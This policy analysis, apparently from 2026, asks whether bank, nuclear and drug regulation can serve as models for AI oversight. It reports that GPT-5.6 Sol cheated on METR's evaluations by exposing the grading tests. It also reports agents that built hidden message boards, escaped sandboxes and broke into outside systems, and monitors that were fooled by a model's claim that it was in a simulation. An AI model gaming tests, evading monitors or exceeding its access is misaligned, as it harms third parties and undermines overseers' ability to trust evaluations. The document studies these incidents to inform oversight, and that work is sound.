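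METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task at which the model would succeed half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is in human working time and doesn't show how long the model itself can run.

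In June 2026, METR (2026) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

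| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Throw them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR trusts |

The answers diverge because a handful of long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the model fails those tasks, the curve falls below 50% early, but if it passes them, the curve hardly falls within the range of the tasks and METR has to guess where beyond that range it would cross. Throwing out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so very different curves fit the remaining data. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

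The highest estimate also shows how a test can stop being useful. Once a model passes nearly every task in a set, testers can't use that set to measure how much better the next model is, so they need harder tasks. Longer tasks take more human effort to write and to time, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

METR said it considered none of the three estimates robust. The choice between them would matter a great deal to a regulator. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest estimate put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest put it far ahead of both. Under a hypothetical law requiring extra safeguards at 40 hours, one method would have put the model well below the threshold and the other two above it.

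METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible expert judgement, but an outsider couldn't recompute it the way a bank's lawyer can recompute a capital ratio.

A regulator could adopt METR's standard method by decree. Finance relies on similar conventions, and 0.025 is also a convention, but using the method this way for AI has two problems. First, the method scores a model as failing when it finds a way round the test, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know about that ability. Second, nobody has shown how much danger a given time horizon implies. The horizon measures capability, and METR says that its evaluation concentrated on capability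 rather than on alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. A very capable model could be well controlled, and a less capable one could do serious damage if a developer gave it too much access.

### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may realise it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, which quotes him, reports the same concern among outside evaluators. Evaluators have begun to test for this awareness directly. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a record of the organisation's work on deceptive AI,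 lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark that covered evaluation awareness, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Evaluation awareness makes good results hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour and would probably catch worse. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A bank supervisor may doubt a rising capital ratio, but wouldn't ordinarily take the rise itself as a warning. A fall in an AI model's recorded misbehaviour, however, could mean either that the model has improved or that it has become better at hiding what it does.

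Some findings avoid this difficulty by only comparing models. In July, Apollo Research reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than its baseline models. (Scheming is when a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't give it.) The comparison is useful, but it can't show that Sol is safe unless somebody has established that the baseline models are safe.

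The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of a long-term goal, but that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse as evaluators move from a single model to a system built around it and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

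Evaluators have started to agree on standards for the conditions of a test, but not yet for its result. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions, which says that an independent evaluation will often need at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five days before its release but got four. Because the standard has no legal force, SecureBio could only narrow its assessment and disclose the shortfall.

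### How good the older numbers were

The comparison so far makes the older regimes look better than they are. Abboud and colleagues cite a 2017 study by O'Brien and Szerszeń, which found that banks' daily value-at-risk estimates were too cautious in the periods before and after the 2008 financial crisis. This is evidence against the frequent accusation that banks gamed the measure, which has had a bad reputation since the crisis. Banks have a reason to be cautious, because underestimating risk costs them more than overestimating it.

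The worse fault is in the definition of value-at-risk, which marks where the worst 1% of days begins but leaves out how bad those days get. A bank could hold a position that makes a little money on 99 days and ruins it on the hundredth, and its value-at-risk would barely change. Banks can therefore game the measure even if every estimate is honest. In March 2026, after a long delay, regulators proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond the cut-off, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026).

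Regulators have also set the number aside when they disliked its consequences. In early 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, losses at the nine most systemically important US banks exceeded their value-at-risk estimates an average of 6.3 times per bank in a single quarter. Under the rule as written, banks' capital requirements would have risen by $3.3 billion during the crash. Regulators first capped the multipliers and then agreed to ignore every day between 6 and 27 March on which losses exceeded the estimates. This was a discretionary decision, but outsiders could test whether it was justified or simply favoured the banks. Abboud and colleagues ran standard risk models on a simple mix of shares and bonds, and even the best model would have fallen short six times. The market had moved outside its usual range, and the banks' models were no worse than the alternatives.

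Nuclear risk is a closer parallel to AI, because core damage is so rare that nobody can check an estimate of one in a million against experience. Analysts instead list the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident and calculate how likely each one is. The colour of a finding therefore depends on a model of the plant that may leave something out. The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because it also considers evidence that it can't put into numbers. NRC staff can also grade findings qualitatively, by considering how much safety margin and how many layers of protection remain, and then assign one of the same four colours.

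The designers of an AI regime could borrow a good deal from this, but the reactor estimate draws on data about parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. A language model has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, so there is little basis for estimating the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Bank regulators also supervise some risks they struggle to measure. FDIC chair Travis Hill doubts that regulators can accurately measure operational risk (the risk of losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems) with a complex standard formula, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

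The numbers used in banking, nuclear power and drug regulation are often wrong too, so inaccurate tests can't be AI's only problem. A bank that underestimates its trading risk finds out within weeks because its losses repeatedly exceed the estimate, and a published rule then makes it hold more capital. No event has yet shown which of METR's estimates was closest, and no law attaches a consequence to any of them.

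### Supervising without a number

Defenders of supervision can reply that Wills's objection to rigid rules is even stronger when nobody knows what to measure. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with close oversight and broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

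This is a good argument against writing METR's 2026 task suite into a statute, but a weaker guide to what officials should do in the meantime. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and are better placed to judge a company's practices than to set detailed rules. Both may be true, but an official who knows too little to write the rule will often struggle to win an argument with the company about whether it has met the principle. Discretion also sets no point at which the official must act. Faced with estimates of 11, 71 and 270 hours, a supervisor could defend ordering a delay or doing nothing, and doing nothing is easier. Congress took that choice away from bank supervisors in 1991 by setting capital ratios at which they had to act.

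A second reply is that examiners can judge how a company manages risk without measuring the risk themselves, much as the Federal Reserve has long relied on banks' own controls. Examiners can check some of this. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal models extensively, sharing incidents, and not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. (Training against it could teach a model to hide its intentions.) An examiner could verify all three practices and find out whether managers had ever delayed a release because of a bad test result.

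Bank examiners can compare a bank's controls with its results. If the controls look excellent but loans keep going bad, something is wrong with the controls. An AI developer might follow every step of its testing procedure even though its model can tell it is being tested, and the examiner would still see a complete file. Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, an examiner who reviews the process can establish that the company decided carefully, but not that it should have released the model.

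A safety case is meant to address the risk itself, through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The developer could try to show that the model isn't capable of scheming, that it couldn't do serious harm even if it schemed, or that the company's controls would stop it. Each argument needs different tests, and the third can work even if the model is hostile. But Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't yet be confident that many of the assumptions behind these arguments hold.

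*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. One assumption is that the developer has thought of all the important threats. Another is that it has drawn out the model's full abilities, which is doubtful if the model may be deliberately underperforming. A third is that the tasks in a test are valid stand-ins for the real danger. The FDA has the same problem when a company measures something like a blood marker instead of whether patients live longer, and its June draft asks for a scientific justification that links the two. Drug companies can look for that link in patients, but AI developers can't cause a catastrophe to check whether their tests predicted it.

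Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. This would create a trigger that doesn't need a numerical scale, which most proposals lack. But they also think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict regulator would have to stop almost every developer, and a lenient one would have to decide how much justification is enough. The word "acceptably" in the definition of a safety case raises the same question. Even when the argument is clear and the evidence honest, a developer and a regulator can still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is tolerable.

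The most practical response is to check narrower claims. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, and proposes that outsiders also examine the training that produced it. In this "training-run assessment", they would look at earlier versions of the model, its behaviour during training, what the training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Outsiders could do the whole assessment or verify the developer's safety claims. METR similarly says that checking whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

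An outsider with the training records has a fair chance of checking a claim such as "we did not train this model against its chain of thought." A law could penalize false claims of this kind before a science of AI risk exists. It would be harder to decide which claims a developer must prove before it may use a model widely. A developer could prove that it had not trained the model against its chain of thought and had responded to every warning sign, and the model could still be dangerous in a way that none of its claims covered. Even after verifying a developer's claims, officials would still need a standard for deciding whether the model was safe enough to use.

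## Developers may not know what their systems have done

A developer can report only what it knows. Most reporting laws rest on the assumption that a firm knows its bad news, would rather keep it quiet, and will disclose it only if it faces a deadline and a penalty. Bank, nuclear and drug regulators can usually rely on that assumption because the firms they oversee learn of most problems by running their business.

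A bank has to keep track of who owes it money or it can't collect. When a borrower misses a payment, the bank's ledger shows it on a known date, and the borrower has a matching record. A reactor's instruments measure temperature and pressure continuously, and its operators are unlikely to miss an automatic shutdown. In a drug trial, doctors examine patients on a set schedule, and patients who feel ill between visits can call. People at these firms may still hide or play down what they see, which is one reason regulators send inspectors.

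AI developers also keep records, and in some ways better ones, since they can save a transcript of what a model wrote and did. But a developer can train and sell a model without reading most of its transcripts, and no human staff could read them all. Anthropic's widest search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Evidence of a serious event can therefore be on a company's servers for months before anyone there knows the event happened.

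### Dates of the 2026 incidents

In several incidents in 2026, AI models working on a developer's internal tests got into computer systems belonging to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Another OpenAI agent, which the company had asked to research medical spending, got into non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Anthropic's Claude models had been told that their hacking exercises were simulations without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

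| Incident | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Claude models get into three organisations' systems | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems | January | August | Later (no date given) |

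The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The other dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic assessment, which added the fourth incident.

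### Knowing late and telling late

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to the Australian government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 55 of those days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the government.

OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over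 rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

A law of that kind could shorten the second delay. If it had required notice within a day of discovery, Australia would have heard after about 56 days instead of 84, but the 55 days before discovery would not have changed. The law would have saved even less time in the other cases, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted the first three organisations after a weekend. Anthropic had taken about three months to discover the earliest of those incidents, and about seven months to discover the one from January.

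A stricter duty could lengthen the first delay. If the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review that it chose to carry out, and the review has since led it to notify more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A less conscientious company could have skipped the review without breaking any reporting rule. Lawmakers could penalise companies for failing to report what they should have known, but courts would then need some idea of how thoroughly a careful developer searches its logs.

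### Signs that OpenAI saw and misread

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face incident. In May, agents in its training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them off it. Around then, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. According to *Who Can Say No?*, engineers didn't understand the wider significance of this traffic until an audit in July.

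On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and knew that the agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store and knocked it offline. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, closed the gaps they had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

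Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alarm led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. It now concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

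It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew" in the sense that a reporting law would need. One team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and others had seen a serious compromise in early July. If a law had required OpenAI to state on 7 July whether it had lost control over any of its agents, its leaders could have said no in good faith, and penalties for dishonesty would not have changed that answer.

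Anthropic, by contrast, found its incidents but misjudged their cause. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. It later reran the most worrying of the three incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence the model saw. The model behaved much the same when given clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

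Anthropic now thinks its models read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and says it relied too heavily on the models' own account of what they believed. It says its first analysis was weak because it hurried to disclose. A regulator that wants prompt reports will therefore receive some sincere but wrong explanations. The nuclear practice of a telephone call followed by a written report allows for this, because the operator can give the facts first and explain them later.

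### Banks and drug companies miss things too

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale found that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had taken unauthorised positions that cost €4.9 billion to close. The bank's inspectors later counted more than 70 alerts that staff had failed to pursue far enough. In 1993, five of the fifteen patients died in an American trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. When the FDA re-examined earlier trials, it found deaths that the drug had probably caused but doctors had attributed to something else.

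OpenAI's handling of its alarms looks much like Société Générale's. Staff at both companies saw something odd, found an explanation that seemed good enough and carried on. People have failed in this way in many industries, so the early signs at OpenAI are weak evidence that AI needs a different kind of regulation. Kerviel also hid his trades, and AI agents can hide what they do. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that agents in OpenAI's tests cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The report is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts convened by the United Nations.

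But the older industries have a good chance of discovering harm eventually, even if they often discover it late, because a bank's losses have to be paid in cash and people made ill by a drug see doctors. When an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation, the people it harms may never notice. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company and the attack on it was the most severe that OpenAI has identified.

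Anthropic's record is therefore more informative about AI than OpenAI's missed alarms. Anthropic had transcripts of its models attacking real companies, but no alarm had alerted it to them, and as far as it knew, it had no reason to search them until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. It began searching two days later and found all three incidents the next day, so the information had been easy to find since the spring.

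### Making developers look

A duty to monitor would address the cause of the problem, and developers already have some of the tools. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic says that the cybersecurity filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its first three incidents. Neither company used these protections in the tests, because filters that block a model also prevent the company from measuring everything the model can do. A filter that raised an alarm without blocking anything would not interfere with that measurement. Regulators could reasonably require at least this kind of alarm in any test of a model's ability to attack computers.

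Searching old logs is more expensive. OpenAI is going through about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It says the work will take months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A developer as large as OpenAI can afford this, but a smaller one might struggle. If a law required every company to search all its logs, most of the money would be spent on processing harmless transcripts.

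Large searches can also miss relevant transcripts. Anthropic limited its first search to about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agents that helped find these transcripts overlooked a set that should have been included, including the one from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, just under 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

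Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. A developer could meet a duty to monitor with a tool that has this weakness, so an examiner would have to ask how the developer had tested its monitors as well as whether it had any.

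OpenAI's alarms in June and July went off as intended, so monitoring would not have helped there. For such cases, regulators could adopt a fixed list of reportable events, as the NRC does. One clear entry would be "An agent reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it", which would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May. California's definition of a critical safety incident would generally have required harm or deception as well.

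The list would have to be short to avoid the FDA's old problem of too many reports, because AI agents could cause minor breaches far faster than patients develop side effects. OpenAI says that neither it nor other developers have a standard for reporting misalignment during training, testing and use, according to SiliconANGLE, so the industry also has no agreed starting point.

Outsiders with direct access can find things that a company has overlooked, and preparing for their review can lead the company to find them itself. Anthropic found its January incident while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate the first three incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has separately reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. No outside team could read hundreds of millions of transcripts by hand, so outsiders would also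 have to rely on automated searches. They would do best to design some of their own instead of rerunning the company's.

Officials who receive reports from several developers could also tell other developers where to look. The UN panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Anthropic started searching for incidents in July because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, and the regulator had told no one, Anthropic might not have found the incidents in its logs. But the regulator could have asked every developer to check its tests for unauthorised internet access, without naming OpenAI. Bank supervisors do something similar in a horizontal review.

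Developers and outside reviewers should state in their reports what they didn't examine. Otherwise, a quarterly report of "no incidents" could come from a company that searched every log or from one that searched none. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* argues that evaluators need to be able to explain what they couldn't check. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the week it took OpenAI to realise that its own agents were responsible. Stating the dates lets readers see that the review doesn't explain why OpenAI was slow.

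A useful statement would give the number of test runs in the period, the share the company searched, the method it used, and the kinds of work it excluded. Anthropic comes fairly close in its later assessment, where it gives the size of each search, admits that the first missed transcripts, and says it has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. An examiner could use the exclusions to choose where to search next.

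But a developer can list only the gaps it knows about. In July, Anthropic couldn't have listed the transcripts it had missed, because it didn't know that those tests had internet access. An examiner could estimate the size of such gaps by adding copies of known incidents to a developer's logs, without saying where, and counting how many the developer's search finds. If the search finds six out of ten, the developer's next report of "no incidents" deserves little weight.

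## AI changes faster than reporting cycles

Even a complete report describes a company as it was on a past date. If the developer has since retrained a model or connected it to new tools, officials are reading about an earlier version of the system. Put crudely, the objection is that AI changes every week while banks, reactors and drugs change every year, so reporting rules borrowed from those industries will always be out of date.

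### How long regulators wait for a report

The older bank, nuclear and drug regimes each combine short deadlines for reporting events with longer intervals for routine reports. The AI laws follow the same pattern.

| Regime | Deadline after an event | Regular reports and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| US banks | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has had a serious computer-security incident | Liquidity data every business day from the largest banks and monthly from other large ones; a Call Report every quarter, generally within 30 days of the quarter's end; a full examination every 12 or 18 months |
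| US reactors | 1 hour after the operator declares an emergency; 4 or 8 hours after other listed events occur; a written report within 60 days of discovery | A summary of changes to the plant at least every 24 months |
| US drug trials | 7 days after the sponsor first hears of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction; 15 days after it determines that another reaction qualifies | A progress report every year |
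| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; a framework review every year |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts; a framework review every year; registration every two years |
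| The EU's Code of Practice | After the developer becomes aware: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | A model report before the model goes on the market; updates at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |

If AI law has a timing problem, the length of its incident-reporting deadlines isn't the main cause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer less time to report an incident than the FDA gives a drug company. California's ordinary deadline equals the longer of the FDA's two, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute. The EU's shortest deadline is two days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and its deadline for a serious cybersecurity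 breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary.

A deadline's starting point matters more. A reactor operator's four hours start at the event itself, while every AI deadline starts only when the developer notices something, which took OpenAI up to 55 days in the Medicare case. The two American states also differ on this. Suppose an engineer finds strong evidence on 1 March that a model has deceived the company in a way that meets the legal definition, and a committee confirms it on 22 March. In New York the report would probably be due on 4 March, because the engineer's evidence supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March, and so report as late as 6 April.

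Neither state requires a follow-up report. A developer that learns more after its initial report "may" amend it, whereas a reactor operator must send the NRC a full written account after its telephone call. A company that revises its explanation of an incident's cause, as Anthropic did in 2026, could leave the first explanation on file uncorrected.

The state laws require routine reports quarterly by default, like a bank's Call Report, but have no counterpart to a bank's daily liquidity data or its examination. In California, a developer can switch to another "reasonable" schedule of its choosing by writing to the state, but in New York, the office that receives these reports must agree to any change.

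### What can change between two reports

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Models that reached the top of the index have stayed there for a median of just seven weeks, though a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led under 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic used its own models to classify the work and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. But a rise of that size in six months would matter to any official who thinks internal use is the main danger. An annual report filed in February would have put the share at under 1%, with the next report not due until February 2027. Quarterly reports would have given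 officials two updates by August.

Suppose a quantity that a regulator cares about doubles every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic gave in June for the length of task that AI models can complete. It would grow eightfold between annual reports, about 1.7-fold between quarterly reports and about 4% between weekly ones. If a developer renewed its registration statement every two years, the quantity would grow 64-fold between renewals. With a doubling time of eight months, it would grow 2.8-fold in a year and 1.3-fold in a quarter. At either rate, quarterly reports would show officials most of the growth they would miss between annual ones.

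Reports also take time to write. If a quarterly summary arrives a month after the period it covers, officials' newest information is between one and four months old. Just before the next summary arrives, the quantity has doubled since the end of the period the last one covered.

More frequent reports help only if the measurement is precise enough to show what changed between them. The range around METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5 to 40 hours, a factor of eight, which is as much as the estimate would grow in a year if it doubled every four months. If developers reported the same score every week, most of the differences between reports would be noise.

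Weekly or daily reports make more sense for things a developer can count. It could report how many agents can reach the internet, how long they run without a person checking them, and how many alarms its monitors raised. Bank supervisors collect daily liquidity data for a similar reason. Banks already track their cash, deposits and maturing debts, so nobody has to design a new test to measure them.

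### Fast accidents and fast products

Older industries can also go wrong in hours. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, and a reactor can go from normal operation to an emergency in minutes. Regulators built the older regimes to handle fast hazards too, with daily filings and the NRC's round-the-clock telephone line.

In those industries, the things a regulator has to understand change slowly. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, and a drug's molecule is the same at the pharmacy as it was in the trial. When a pump fails, an inspector can draw on years of knowledge about that pump. The telephone call reporting the failure can be short because the NRC already knows most of what it needs.

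Banks are closer to AI in speed, since a trading desk can reverse its position within an hour. But the new position still consists of loans, bonds, derivatives and deposits, which examiners already understand. An AI developer can give a model abilities that the developer's last report didn't mention and that nobody yet knows how to test.

The contrast between AI and the older industries is therefore strongest for examinations and product approvals. If each model stayed at the top of Epoch's index for the median seven weeks, the lead would change about seven times between annual examinations. Approvals have a further problem because each one covers a specific version of a product. The FDA can spend most of a year reviewing a drug application because the drug will stay the same, but a regulator that spent that long on a model would often approve one its developer had already replaced.

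Even a quick outside evaluation, such as the four weeks that the AEF-1 standard often calls for, takes more than half of the median time a model stays at the top. An evaluator who starts on release day and finishes on schedule typically has three weeks left before a newer model takes the lead.

### Reporting when something changes

One remedy is to require a report whenever a developer does something that could alter the risk, instead of on a fixed schedule. California and New York already do this with their transparency reports, which are due when a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. But each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, and a model that stays inside the company never triggers one of these reports.

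In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that thresholds based on training compute leave out much of what makes a finished model more capable. A developer can let the model reason for longer, run it many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to tools and a lasting memory. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does much more computation on each answer. The second model would fall below both the American and the European thresholds.

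California and New York close part of this gap by counting the computing power a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model's weights. Neither state counts the computing power a model uses while it runs, so a developer could let an existing model run unattended for a week instead of an hour without changing the total under either law.

Better triggers would follow what a model can do and what it has permission to do. A developer might have to report before it first uses a model internally, gives it access to the internet, lets it start training runs, or allows it to work for longer without a person checking. The older regimes offer two models for this:

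- A drug sponsor must tell the FDA about a planned change to a trial's protocol before making it, if the change significantly affects patients' safety.
- A reactor operator may make many changes without asking, but section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations requires prior approval for some, such as a change that could cause a type of accident the operator hasn't analysed. It records the rest and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

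The nuclear rule suits an industry that makes many small changes, because the regulator does not have to read about most of them. It works because each plant has a detailed safety analysis on file, and engineers can compare a proposed change with that analysis. An AI developer has no accepted list of accidents to check a change against, so it would have to rely on a cruder list of permissions and test results.

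A reporting trigger could also miss a large change made in small steps. Ten changes that each improve a model by 7% nearly double its performance, yet a developer could honestly describe each one as minor. The trigger should therefore compare the current model with the version in the last report, not with yesterday's. A developer that reports nothing may have made no changes, or may not have run the test that would have shown them, so a regulator would need to keep the quarterly report as a backstop.

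Automatic monitoring could catch some of what developers fail to report. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. But these fifteen are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates. Developers run their internal models themselves, so a feed from their systems would help a regulator supervise an honest developer far more than a dishonest one.

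### Publishing how far checking has fallen behind

*Who Can Say No?* instead proposes making the delay in checking visible, without at first changing the pace of development. For each new generation of frontier system, the developer would publish two numbers. The first is the time to build, from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review defined in advance. The review would cover what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

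According to the paper, checking can reasonably take longer than building, so there is no ratio of the two at which a company loses control. The danger is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next generation before it has dealt with important findings about the last.

To see how review debt grows, suppose a developer finishes a model every seven weeks and has one outside team, which needs ten weeks for each review. The review of the first model ends ten weeks after the developer finishes it. The review of the seventh ends 28 weeks after, by which time the developer has finished four more. A second team would clear the queue, but each review would still take ten weeks, so the developer would still finish a newer model before the review ended.

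To deal with that remaining delay, each developer would publish a rule in advance stating what it must finish before its next consequential step. The rule could require it to run certain evaluations, review serious incidents, and either resolve specified uncertainties or explicitly accept them. In the hypothetical case, the rule might bar the developer from giving an eighth model access to its training code until the team had finished checking the seventh. The main advantage of such a rule is that it would tie the pace of development to the pace of checking without requiring anyone to measure the risk itself.

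The rule has a loophole because it lets companies accept uncertainties. A company in a hurry could accept all of them and proceed, leaving only a record that it had done so. That record wouldn't prevent an accident, but it would have some value afterward because the company couldn't claim ignorance.

*Who Can Say No?* expects companies to game the numbers as soon as they matter. A developer could start timing the building work late, or write completion criteria so narrow that they exclude anything worrying. Reviewers could also say they have finished without understanding the system. The paper proposes an independent supervisor who would time both building and review, hold the raw logs and check a sample of decisions. Until one exists, the developer would do its own timing and publish its definitions.

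The rule would also be voluntary at first, which would weaken it most where competition is strongest. The paper accepts that a binding pause would put the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage, so it proposes that pauses take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up. Until then, a developer that crossed its own limit would have to explain itself publicly but could carry on.

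### A banking-style warning system

Reports on one company at a time can miss a danger building up across the industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) addresses this by adapting Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Those standards require banks to hold capital against their own risks, and more when credit across the economy grows unusually fast. Mehta's version covers internal AI systems and has two layers.

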